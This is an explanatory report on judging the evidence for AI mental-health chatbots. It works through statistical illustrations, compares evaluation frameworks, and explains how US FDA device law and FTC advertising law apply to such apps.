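1. Which version did the researchers test? Evidence about a scripted chatbot is little help in judging its generative successor, however good the study.
2. What did they compare it with? The unexplained "2.3 times faster" claim fails at this point.
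3. How did they measure the result? Satisfaction is not a symptom score. Even a standard questionnaire may become unreliable when a chatbot asks the questions. Golden and Aboujaoude point out that researchers validated the PHQ-9 with fixed wording and order, which a language model may change.
4. Who took part? For *Patterns of Engagement With an AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health*, researchers surveyed users of an app called Mental, but only those who had completed at least five sessions. Anyone who disliked the chatbot and left after one had no chance to say so.
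5. Who dropped out? The people who stay are often the ones the product suits.
6. Who paid? The company behind Mental gave each person who completed the survey a $20 gift card. Such payments are common and do not make the answers false, but people may be a little kinder to a product when its maker has just promised them money.
7. Who could block publication? A company with a veto can publish its good results and shelve the others, and every study it publishes may still be accurate. If researchers register a study publicly before it starts, outsiders can at least notice that a result is missing.

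Financial interests come near the end because they are only a reason to look harder for flaws, while testing the wrong version of an app or having no comparison is itself a flaw.

### Illustration: "80% of users improved"

Suppose 10,000 people start using an app. Eight weeks later, 400 still use it and fill in a questionnaire, and 320 of them report improvement. The company advertises that 80 percent of users improved. That is true of the people who answered, but they are only 4 percent of those who started, and the 320 who reported improvement are 3.2 percent.

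The survey did not include the 9,600 people who left, some of whom may have stopped using the app because they felt better. Based on the survey alone, the share of all users who improved could be anywhere from 3.2 percent, if none of those people improved, to 99.2 percent, if all of them did.

Losses on this scale are realistic, given the 15-day retention of about 4 percent that Madrid Cagigal and colleagues cite. Even if 80 percent of everyone who started had improved, the company would need a comparison group to show that the app caused the improvement.

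### Illustration: 100 tests without a failure

Suppose a tester sends an app 100 crisis messages and gets 100 acceptable replies. If the app fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* acceptable replies in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95 percent bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. With 100 tests, the bound is about 3 percent. An app that mishandles 3 percent of crisis messages would have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 100. To lower the bound to one in a thousand, the tester would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

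The formula also assumes that the tests resemble what users write and are statistically independent, meaning that one result does not affect the next. Common Sense Media's 3,100 exchanges are not 3,100 statistically independent tests, because many belonged to the same conversation.

### Illustration: a crisis detector that is "99% accurate"

Suppose an app's crisis detector flags 99 percent of users who are at risk (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm for 1 percent of the others. Suppose also that 0.15 percent of the app's users are at risk, which is OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT.

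| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 150 | 99,850 | 100,000 |
| Alerts | about 149 | about 999 | about 1,147 |

Only about 13 percent of the alerts concern someone at risk. The company could still call the detector 99 percent accurate, because it classifies 99 percent of all users correctly.

Whether 13 percent is good enough depends on what an alert does. If the app asks a follow-up question or shows a helpline number, nearly seven unnecessary alerts for each necessary one seem acceptable. If it calls a parent or the police, most of the calls would be about people who were not at risk. The percentage also depends heavily on how many users are at risk. In a clinic where 5 percent of patients are at risk, about 84 percent of the same detector's alerts would be correct, so a company cannot use the clinic's figure to describe a general-audience app.

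### What only the company can see

Only OpenAI can search hundreds of millions of its users' conversations, so no outsider could have produced its 0.15 percent figure. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, note that the figure comes from the company's own classifiers and that nobody has verified it independently. When a risk is this rare, even small classifier errors can greatly distort the count. The detector in the illustration would flag 1.15 percent of all users, nearly eight times the true share, so readers need to know a classifier's error rates before they can rely on its count.

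The main strength of a company's evidence is its scale. Any outside tester would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, but a company with a million conversations could find about a hundred examples. It can also use its logs to see when people leave, how long they stay and whether complaints rise after an update. Evidence from a company is most believable when it reflects badly on the product, as with the "hungover" reply that Woebot Health's own staff reported.

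Incident records are also useful, but they omit anything nobody noticed. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* covers patients who used Wysa while in a referral pathway for mental-health care. Four users triggered the app's escalation feature themselves, and the software flagged suicidal language from one user. Staff reviewed both kinds of alert. The researchers found no adverse events in the patients' notes, but acknowledged that the notes would include only what patients or crisis services had reported.

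Such records cannot show how many users were in danger but neither pressed the button nor used words the software recognized. Common Sense Media's testers could find such misses because they knew what they had told the app. A company could find them by having clinicians read a random sample of conversations that raised no alert, and could publish how many should have.

Independent tests remain rare in the research literature. In *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling*, Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies of counseling chatbots and found none that reported independent clinical validation in real-world care. Their search ended in May 2025. For many products, a buyer has only the company's evidence and must decide how much to discount it.

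### Scoring frameworks

A school or employer cannot spend three months testing every app it might buy. Researchers have therefore proposed frameworks, or standard criteria for judging a product. Golden and Aboujaoude compared seven of them in October 2026. One, GenAI4MH, is ethical guidance with no procedure for assessing a product. The table shows the other six.

| Framework | What an assessor does | Result | Testing so far |
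|---|---|---|---|
| FAITA-MH | Reviews a product in six areas, including credibility, crisis management and transparency | Score | No formal validation |
| READI | Reviews readiness for use, including safety, privacy, equity and effectiveness | Written assessment, no score | No validation study |
| MHealth-EVAL | Acts out common scenarios with the chatbot and labels its replies | Labels | By its authors, on their own chatbot |
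| ESHRO | Combines human and automated ratings of replies | Score, with a separate safe-or-unsafe label | By its authors, on their own chatbot |
| CES-LCC | Fills in 27 items that came out of a panel of 16 experts | Score | First consistency checks, by its authors |
| Thera-Turing Test | Rates conversations without knowing whether a therapist or a chatbot wrote the replies | Ratings | Example by its authors |

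Golden and Aboujaoude, who created FAITA-MH, concluded that whenever a framework had been validated, its own authors had done it. They chose the seven frameworks for influence and variety and did not search systematically, so the finding may not hold for every framework. It does fit another one, READI, which researchers applied to 114 studies in a project described by Suhas and colleagues. The studies met an average of 1.3 of READI's 12 criteria. Three of READI's four authors were on the research team.

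The lack of outside validation matters because a score is useful only if different people would give the same app roughly the same score. If only the inventors have used a framework, nobody knows whether one school district might give an app 40 points and another give it 70.

A framework can also reward an app for a feature that does not work. An assessor with a checklist might give Wysa credit for its crisis procedure and safety plan, but it took a tester acting out a crisis to discover that the procedure could be bypassed and the plan was lost. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* (Knysh and Pohrebniak, 2026) presents a 65-point instrument for crisis support. Knysh and Pohrebniak also tried out their instrument themselves, on six commercial products, and one of the two researchers works for Elomia Health, which sells a mental-health chatbot.

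MindBench and VERA-MH are benchmarks, so they test a chatbot's replies but do not cover matters such as who funds the product. MindBench's developers worked with the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US advocacy group, and use raters with personal experience of mental-health problems. None of the seven frameworks reports involving such people in designing its criteria. For VERA-MH, Suhas and colleagues cite an agreement of 0.77 among clinicians and 0.81 between the AI grader and the clinicians' consensus. A careful buyer would want both a good benchmark result and a good FAITA-MH score, because they measure different things.

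### Would dated ratings work?

Golden and Aboujaoude propose tying every rating to a documented version and date, which is easy to support in principle but harder to apply to real tests. *Ethical evaluation of AI-supported mental health applications* recorded versions, including Wysa 3.8.4 and Youper 6.06.006, but those numbers identify the software on the phone, not the language model on the server. The review ran from April to November 2025, long enough for the model or its instructions to change several times.

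Common Sense Media tested Wysa from January 15 to April 29, 2026, but its rating doesn't specify a model version. Wysa has reported making about seven rounds of improvements a month, which would mean around 25 during the test. If each round invalidated the rating, it would have been out of date long before publication.

A workable rule would have to separate large changes from small ones. A new model or crisis procedure could require a full assessment, while a minor edit could require only a quick repeat of a fixed set of test messages. Companies could tune their products to messages they had seen, so assessors would have to keep the test messages secret, as *K-Bench* does.

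Golden and Aboujaoude would also let products built on general-purpose models rely on published benchmarks for those models. This is the weakest part of the plan. Moore and colleagues found that therapeutic instructions greatly improved models' replies, though in *K-Bench* such instructions helped mainly weaker models. Two apps built on the same model could therefore differ a good deal in safety, but a benchmark of the model alone would give them the same score.

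The registry would depend on companies to disclose updates, and on suppliers to tell those companies about them. Even without that cooperation, testers could publish an entry such as "consumer app, tested January to April 2026, model undisclosed." A school that reads the entry two years later would at least know to ask for more recent test results.

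## When an app counts as a medical device in the United States

A company can sell an AI mental-health app in the United States without first showing a federal agency any evidence, unless the app is a medical device. Federal law defines a device as a product intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or other condition, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Because the definition depends on intended use, two companies could sell identical software and only one of them would be selling a device.

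The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that the agency looks for the "objective intent" of the people responsible for a product's labeling. Their statements, the product's design and the way they distribute it are all evidence of that intent. The founder's private intentions therefore do not determine whether an app is a medical device. If an app opens with a depression questionnaire and the company sells it through psychiatric clinics, the FDA could reasonably conclude that the company intends it for depression, even if the company never mentions depression.

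In December 2016 Congress excluded software from the definition of a medical device if it is intended for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. The FDA explains how it interprets this exclusion in *General Wellness*, guidance it revised on January 6, 2026. Such guidance describes the agency's current thinking and is not binding. The law firm Honigman, in *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*, considered the revision far from a wholesale change, though some commentators saw it as deregulation.

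### One app under three descriptions

Suppose a company has built a generative chatbot that talks users through their worries with techniques from CBT. It is considering three ways to describe the app, and the software is the same each time. The FDA's guidance comes down to three questions:

1. Do the claims concern only general health, such as relaxation, stress management, sleep or self-esteem, without mentioning a disease? If so, skip to question 3.
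2. If the claims do mention a disease, do they go no further than a healthy habit that "may help to reduce the risk of" a chronic condition or "may help living well with" it? And do experts generally accept that link? If not, the wellness policy does not apply.
3. Is the product low risk? It is not if it is invasive or implanted, or if its technology could endanger people without specific regulatory controls.

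The claim "helps you manage stress" easily passes the first question, because stress management is on the FDA's list. The agency's nearest example is software that plays music to "soothe and relax" people, which it does not consider a device function. The third question, about risk, is harder because the FDA's examples of risky wellness products all involve physical hazards, such as sunlamps, implants, lasers and needles. A chatbot has none of these, so its maker can call it low risk with some justification. But unlike a music player, a chatbot can give a bad answer to a user who mentions suicide.

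Finding such chatbots risky might not help the FDA much, because Congress's exclusion for wellness software depends on the software's purpose and contains no test of risk. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) points out that the statute itself excludes this software, whereas other wellness products depend on the FDA's choice not to enforce its rules. To regulate a dangerous stress chatbot as a device, the agency would probably have to show that the chatbot's real purpose was something other than managing stress.

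An app described as "Helps with your anxiety disorder" is a device. The description fails the first two questions because it names a disorder and offers help with the disorder itself. The FDA gives "helps treat an anxiety disorder" as an example of a claim outside the policy. Leaving out "treat" is unlikely to change the result, because the legal definition of a device also covers mitigation.

The company could still say nearly the same thing. One of the FDA's acceptable examples is software that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety" as part of a healthy lifestyle. Another coaches breathing and relaxation for people with migraine. A chatbot that teaches slow breathing might qualify, but it is hard to see how using CBT to work through someone's panic attacks would count as promoting a healthy lifestyle.

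The third description, "AI therapist" with a disclaimer that the app does not diagnose or treat any condition, is the least certain. It names no disease, and the guidance does not mention therapists or chatbots. In one of the FDA's examples, a fitness wearable counts as a wellness product when its maker labels it for exercise only and disclaims any use in diagnosis, but the rest of that product's labeling agrees with the disclaimer. The FDA expects all promotional material for a wellness product to stay within its stated purpose, and the word "therapist" suggests treatment. In its 2025 briefing, the agency gave "AI therapists" as an example of a new kind of medical device, although it added that the briefing set no policy. A disclaimer that contradicts the product's name should therefore carry little weight, and the app is probably a device. The guidance does not settle the point, and many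 companies are willing to take the risk, judging by the "AI therapy" apps that KFF Health News counted in Apple's store.

In its revised guidance, the FDA now states that a product is not a wellness product if its advertising includes claims of "medical or clinical grade". This may explain why Lyra Health stopped calling its chatbot "clinical-grade", though the company gave no reason.

The FDA's statement comes in a passage about sensors that measure the body, so it may not apply to chatbots. If it did, the same list would rule out any reference to a specific disease, which contradicts the "living well with anxiety" example. It would also rule out prompts that recommend a specific clinical action, so an app could lose its wellness status by telling a suicidal user to go to a hospital, which the FDA is unlikely to have intended.

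### What the maker of a device has to do

Some low-risk devices never go through review because the FDA uses "enforcement discretion", meaning that the rules apply but the agency does not currently intend to enforce them. Examples in its briefing include software that offers a coping "skill of the day" to people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition when their anxiety rises, and software that sends reminders and encouragement to people recovering from addiction. A chatbot that holds an open-ended conversation does much more than either.

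Other devices need the agency's permission before they go on sale, and there are three main routes:

- **510(k)** is for devices of low to moderate risk. The company shows that its device is as safe and effective as a similar one already legally on the market, called the predicate.
- **De Novo** is also for low to moderate risk, but for a new kind of device that has no predicate. The FDA creates a category for it, usually with special requirements such as clinical data or particular warnings.
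- **Premarket approval** is for high-risk devices. The company has to demonstrate safety and effectiveness without leaning on an earlier product.

By November 2025 the FDA had authorized fewer than twenty digital mental-health devices through these routes. Most require a prescription, and each is for a specific condition, such as insomnia. One device category covers computerized behavioral therapy that patients use alongside their usual care. The maker of a generative chatbot could use such a program as its predicate, but it would have to argue that replies nobody has read in advance are as safe as fixed lessons. De Novo looks like the more realistic route for the first generative chatbot.

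Because people in mental-health trials respond strongly to placebos, the FDA typically expects randomized trials with a sham or active comparison. Ideally, the comparison product matches the real one in everything except the therapy. The weather chatbot that Torous and Cipriani imagined would roughly fit that description.

A device maker also has to deal with the FDA when it changes its software, but a predetermined change control plan lets it get certain future changes approved in advance. For instance, a company might commit in its application to retraining its crisis classifier every three months and releasing the new version only if it misses no more test messages than the old one. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, a retraining that passes the test needs no further application. Switching to another supplier's language model would need a new application unless the plan covered that too.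 For software that adapts over time, the agency says it would also look at how the company tracks performance and tells users about automatic changes.

Under device law, the maker of a wellness product needs no such plan and can replace the whole model without notifying anyone.

### The advisory committee's meeting

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts who give the agency nonbinding advice, met on November 6, 2025. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Michelle Tarver, head of the agency's device center, told members that the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices. None was a generative AI product for a mental-health condition.

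The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the committee's discussion of a hypothetical chatbot, built on a language model, that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The patient in the scenario had repeatedly refused therapy but was willing to try software. Members thought such a device could help more people earlier, especially in rural areas. They wanted a clinician to examine the patient first, partly to rule out physical causes, and to agree on a plan in case the symptoms got worse.

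The committee advised against relying on waitlist controls. That advice would count against the Therabot, Flourish and Mindsurf trials, which all used one. Members also wanted companies to measure how well patients function in daily life, report how many danger signs the device missed, and recruit people who resemble real patients. They said testing should begin under clinicians' supervision, which should be reduced in stages. After release, they wanted companies to watch for worsening performance, overuse, and gradual spread into uses the FDA had not authorized. Several members thought the label should identify the underlying model.

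The FDA then asked about three increasingly risky versions of the imaginary chatbot. The first would be sold without a prescription to people with diagnosed depression, the second would diagnose and treat depression by itself, and the third would do so for several conditions related to sadness. The committee would consider the first version only for mild cases. It judged that current AI could not reliably do what the second requires, such as ruling out other illnesses and detecting suicidal thoughts, and it rated the third the most dangerous. Members were also strongly uncomfortable with any use by people under 22 without a prescription.

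The consumer apps already on sale look most like that last step. Anyone who feels sad can download one without a diagnosis or a doctor's involvement. They differ from the committee's worst case mainly in that their makers do not claim to diagnose or treat anything.

Thomas Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, defended this arrangement. He told the committee that the company's app, Ash, supports people with stress and relationship difficulties. He argued that people who cannot get care are turning to generative AI anyway, and that a well-designed product can help them at low risk. He said the FDA's existing framework dealt with the main risks, and he asked the committee to affirm that generative wellness products can stay low risk under it.

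This argument is partly persuasive, because stress and quarrels are not diseases, and strict rules for careful companies could push users toward general-purpose chatbots. But it depends on who uses Ash and for what. When John Torous asked how Slingshot separates wellness from medical use, Hull pointed to repeated notices that Ash cannot diagnose and that users must combine it with professional care. In the company's own study, more than a third of users were taking psychiatric medication, so many evidently had a diagnosed condition. The study's figures also imply that at least 39 percent had neither medication nor psychotherapy, despite the notices. The study also reported changes in depression, which is inconsistent with presenting Ash as unrelated to disease.

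Diana Zuckerman, president of the research organization NCHR, rejected the distinction between wellness and mental health, saying that the two overlap and that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. She doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed warnings such as Hull's notices. She considered 510(k) review inappropriate for these products and wanted randomized trials for the other two routes. She also questioned how an understaffed agency could keep track of software that constantly changes.

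Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen was less confident that FDA review would protect users. He said the agency had cleared digital devices on limited evidence before and tended to approve first and look for problems later. He wanted it to examine how a model's behavior might change over time before authorizing it. He also warned that companies could use an authorization as a defense against users they had harmed.

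The committee did not give Slingshot the affirmation it wanted. Members asked instead for precise definitions that would separate therapy from wellness.

### The discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA's next major step was a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on August 18, 2026. The paper is not guidance, even in draft, and the agency left open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). After a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, the main guidance took years.

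*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) sets out a way to rate software's risk along two axes. The first is what the software does, which has four levels: giving information without directing anyone, directing the user to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting entirely on its own. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

A mental-health chatbot is hard to place on this grid because the harm from a wrong suggestion might vary widely within one conversation. Wrongly suggesting a walk after a bad day does little harm, but wrongly suggesting that someone stop taking a psychiatric drug could do severe harm. Almost every generative chatbot would fall near the top of the harm axis if rated by its worst plausible reply, but many would fall near the bottom if rated by their advertised subject. Covington also points out that the FDA did not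 say which functions count as devices, so the grid does not help a company work out whether the rules apply to it.

For devices that do need review, the FDA is considering a "competency" assessment loosely modeled on how doctors qualify. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a company would first test its product against benchmarks for safety, clinical skill, and performance across varied conditions. It would then confirm the results with real or realistic patients, though not always in a new clinical trial. The FDA would assess the deployed product, so good results for the underlying model alone would probably not be enough. The agency is stricter on this point than Golden and Aboujaoude, who would let some products rely on published benchmarks for general-purpose models.

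This approach would suit some generative devices better than others. If software drafts a report on an X-ray, experts can check the draft against the image. Experts can also judge whether a chatbot's reply to a depressed user is appropriate, but they can't tell from the reply whether the user will feel better in two months than they would have with a placebo. For a treatment claim, the trials the advisory committee wanted would still be hard to replace.

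Under another proposal, a supplier that rents its model to app companies could voluntarily send the FDA a confidential "master file" about the model, which those companies could refer to with the supplier's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this in MedTech Dive to a capsule maker that shares its recipe with the FDA but not with the drug company that buys the capsules. Filing would not authorize the model, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), and the app company would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective. A master file could fill some of the gaps in what app companies know about their models, but a supplier could decline to file one, and a file could go out of date as soon as the model changed. The FDA therefore also asked how device makers could detect suppliers' updates.

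The agency also raised the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterward. Companies might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the model changed, have independent clinicians read samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. This is reasonable because test results quickly go out of date and small tests easily miss rare failures. But the first users would bear the extra risk, and the plan would fail if the monitoring were inadequate. Abrams had objected to this kind of postponement in November. Lenz, a device-regulation specialist, notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

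The comment period closed on October 19. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments with competing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks the FDA to refine them and to exclude software that is not legally a device. By contrast, the policy director of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that companion and other chatbots need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

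An earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices had produced a similar split. Healthcare Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after release, while device companies wanted the FDA to keep to its existing rules.

### The TEMPO pilot and later authorizations

The FDA's TEMPO pilot (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) lets companies offer products to patients without premarket authorization while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, has an AI voice agent that delivers CBT over the phone, according to MedTech Dive. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) objects that medical AI may reach patients before it is shown to be safe.

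The FDA never requires the maker of a wellness app to prove anything. TEMPO does produce data, but it does not amount to authorization, so a participant that advertised itself as "FDA-approved" would be making a false claim.

In September 2026 a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized any generative AI device. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, checked the FDA's list on September 29 and found 1,614 AI-enabled devices, none of them a generative product for mental health, which agrees with the department's statement. Moen was writing for an app company and wrongly reported that the FDA had done nothing in public since the November meeting, overlooking the August paper. Moen also notes that on July 30 the FDA cleared Motivista, a prescription digital treatment for the "negative"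 symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation, but Motivista is not a conversational AI.

The FDA had still not issued guidance on generative devices by early November, when *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) described it as a policy the agency planned to develop. The device center's list of planned documents for the fiscal year includes guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental-health devices, though.

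### Why Woebot closed

Woebot Health had been seeking FDA authorization when it closed its app in 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told STAT that the closure was largely due to the cost and difficulty of meeting the agency's requirements. Citing earlier accounts, *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the closure to the FDA's lack of a settled approach to such software and to competition from language-model products whose makers had not sought authorization.

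The first reason does not fit the scripted Woebot very well, because the FDA already had a category for computerized behavioral therapy, and a chatbot with prewritten replies is fairly close to that. It makes more sense for a generative successor, which the company had tested but never sold. The company may have been left with a scripted product that was losing its appeal and a generative one with no clear route to market.

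Another possible explanation is financial. Cooper and colleagues write that most companies that had sought FDA approval for non-AI mental-health tools went bankrupt during the process or soon after it. If some failed after completing the process, review cannot have been their only problem. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a US agency that funds health research, told the advisory committee that insurers tend to favor FDA-cleared prescription products but worry that few patients keep using digital tools. Insurers also want evidence that the tools lower costs. Authorization may therefore make insurance payments possible without bringing in much revenue.

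These explanations are compatible, since the cost of review is a greater disadvantage when competitors do not have to pay it. Only the company's accounts could show how much each factor mattered. Woebot's closure is therefore weak evidence that FDA review alone drives good products off the market, but it shows that a company could spend years seeking authorization while rivals sold to the same users without it.

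### Does it pay to claim less?

Critics say this system rewards companies for claiming less while selling the same product. The invented app supports their argument, because users would get identical replies whether it was advertised with "helps you manage stress," which keeps it outside device law, or "helps with your anxiety disorder," which brings it in. Earkick and Lyra have also softened their wording, with no reported change to either chatbot. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig" and that most generative AI tools in medicine are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" until the agency makes its requirements clear.

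The system is reasonable in that a company without evidence that its app treats anxiety should not say that it does, and the law is meant to make that stronger claim expensive. Cooper and colleagues interviewed experts who compared modest wellness tools to nutritional supplements, which are sold on small promises, and treatment tools to over-the-counter drugs, which are sold for specific relief. Some considered the supplement model responsible as long as the risks were as small as the promises, while others did not accept it even then.

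With a chatbot, though, the company can promise less without reducing the risk. A dangerous reply to a suicidal user is just as dangerous if the app store listing mentions only stress. The charge is therefore weak on effectiveness, because users of the modestly described app were promised less, but much stronger on safety.

The FDA can in principle look beyond a company's wording, because a product's design and distribution are also evidence of its intended use. But the agency has stated that it does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products to determine whether they are devices, so a company that words its claims carefully has little reason to expect an investigation.

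Insurers' preference for cleared products gives companies a reason to seek authorization, but only if they want insurers to pay for their apps. A company that relies on subscriptions gains little from authorization, so the incentive to keep claims modest is strongest for makers of consumer apps, which are also the least likely to have human supervision. The FDA could narrow the gap by interpreting intended use more broadly. Generation Patient proposes oversight of every chatbot regardless of how its maker markets it, but that would very probably require Congress to change the definition of a device.

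## Advertising law and claims about AI

An app company can stay outside medical-device law by promising only to help with stress, but advertising law still covers that promise. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive and unfair business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, can enforce it against most businesses. Companies can advertise without the FTC's prior approval. The agency investigates afterward, and many of its cases end in a settlement.

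### How the FTC proves deception

The FTC still judges deception by the test in its 1983 policy statement. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material. According to the FTC's plain-language advice, "material" means important to a consumer's decision to buy or use the product.

The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone believed the claim. It judges an advertisement by the overall impression it gives, so a literally true statement can be deceptive, and fine print rarely corrects a headline that it contradicts. When a company aims an advertisement at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A disclaimer in a privacy policy would therefore probably do little to correct the impression given by an app that has "AI Therapy"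 in its name and promises help during panic attacks.

Unfairness is a separate charge. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. In principle, the FTC could bring this charge over an app that mishandles crises even if the company advertised it accurately.

The substantiation rule requires companies to have a reasonable basis for a claim before they make it. The FTC can therefore win a case by showing that a company lacked adequate evidence, without proving that its app doesn't work. For health claims, the FTC expects "competent and reliable scientific evidence." According to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, the agency's 2022 guidance treats randomized trials as the most reliable evidence and as what experts would generally require. The guidance doesn't set a number of trials, but the results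 should be statistically significant and clinically meaningful.

Some industry lawyers think the FTC's guidance on health claims asks for more evidence than the law requires. Kelley Drye's *Misguided* argues that the guidance replaced a flexible standard with a general demand for randomized trials, whatever the health claim. In 2015, in a case about POM Wonderful's pomegranate juice, a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's demand for a randomized trial to support disease claims but rejected its demand for two. Kelley Drye's objection is therefore weaker for an app that claims to treat an anxiety disorder than for one that claims to help people relax.

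### "Clinically proven to reduce anxiety"

The phrase "clinically proven to reduce anxiety" claims both that the app reduces anxiety and that clinical research has proved it. A company that advertises a particular level of proof must have that level of proof. If its evidence is promising but incomplete, "clinically proven" is deceptive even if the app later turns out to work. The FTC presumes that health claims are material, so a dispute would be about the evidence.

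If a company sold exactly the version of Therabot that Dartmouth tested, with the same staff supervision, it would have a randomized trial showing a large and statistically significant effect on anxiety. But the trial's comparison group was a waitlist. The FTC would ask whether experts accept that comparison as proof, and the FDA's advisers probably would not. The company would be much safer advertising that users' anxiety fell more than that of people on a waitlist.

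Evidence must also apply to the product being sold. A supplement maker cannot rely on a study of a different formula, and the FTC could apply the same reasoning to a chatbot that has changed since its trial.

Adding "up to" to an advertised figure may not protect the advertiser legally. In 2012 the FTC settled with several sellers of replacement windows who had advertised energy savings of "up to" a certain percentage. The settlements barred such claims unless the sellers had evidence that nearly all customers would save that much. The seller of an app advertised as reducing anxiety "by up to 50%" would struggle to meet that standard.

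### "Powered by AI" on a scripted app

If an app only follows fixed rules, the claim "powered by AI" is probably false. If a learned classifier chooses among prewritten scripts, as it did in Woebot, the claim is literally true. The FTC would then have to argue that the phrase implies something more, such as software that composes its own replies. A survey of likely users could show whether they understand it that way.

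Whether the difference is material depends on the buyer. Someone who is tired of canned replies and subscribes to get a real conversation has a good complaint. Someone who only wants a breathing exercise may not care how the app chooses it, and a cautious user might prefer a script. An employer comparing two vendors' prices would probably care more than any of them, and the FTC Act protects businesses when they are the customers. Investors care too, but securities law covers what companies tell them.

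The FTC would have a reasonable case if a company charged for the app and advertised its conversational ability, but a weak one if "AI" appeared once in a list of features. The opposite mistake, advertising that clinicians approved every reply when a language model writes some of them, is more serious. It misleads users about safety, which most people would consider material.

### The cases so far

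The FTC appears never to have brought a case over an AI mental-health app's claims of benefit. Its cases about AI products include those over Evolv's security scanner and IntelliVision's facial-recognition software. Several other cases are useful analogies for claims about mental-health apps.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a chatbot it called "the world's first robot lawyer." The FTC alleged in September 2024 that the company had neither tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer nor hired lawyers to check its work. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The final order, approved in January 2025, bars it from advertising that its service performs like a real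 lawyer without sufficient evidence. The FTC's case summary describes the ban more broadly, as covering claims to substitute for any professional service. Under that description, DoNotPay would also need evidence before advertising a robot therapist, but the order does not bind any other company.

The FTC could use the same reasoning against the maker of an "AI therapist" by asking how it had tested the app in comparison with human therapists. The company would probably reply that everyone knows an AI therapist is software and that the name promises no particular quality. That defense is stronger than DoNotPay's, because the FTC accused DoNotPay of presenting its chatbot as an adequate substitute for a lawyer's expertise. The defense is weaker if the app's advertising also compares its price with a therapist's fee.

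The FTC's case against Cox Media Group concerned a service that did not use AI as advertised. Cox and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, offered small businesses "Active Listening," which supposedly used AI to detect buying intentions in conversations near people's phones and smart speakers. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of 1010 Digital Works LLC*, quotes a sales presentation: "Yes, your devices are listening to you." The FTC alleged that the firms were instead reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup, and that only a fraction of the people on the lists lived near the businesses that had paid to reach them.

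Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each to fund refunds for Cox's customers. The FTC (2026) finalized the orders in August. They bar the firms from misrepresenting their marketing services, and PPC Land reports that they last 20 years. Each violation of such an order can cost a firm up to $53,088.

The firms said people had "opted in" by accepting various apps' terms of service, but the FTC rejected this as consent for such an invasive use of data. A mental-health chatbot company that claims in its advertising to use conversations "with your consent" could face the same objection. The FTC also charged the two smaller firms with giving Cox the means to deceive its own customers, because they had supplied the misleading sales copy. A vendor that writes false marketing material for an employer or clinic to pass on could face this charge too.

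That charge would be much harder to bring against a company that only supplies the language model. In December 2025 the FTC canceled an earlier settlement with Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, and criticized how broadly it had applied the same theory in that case. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) describes the Cox charge as a return to the traditional version of the theory, in which one company gives another deceptive material.

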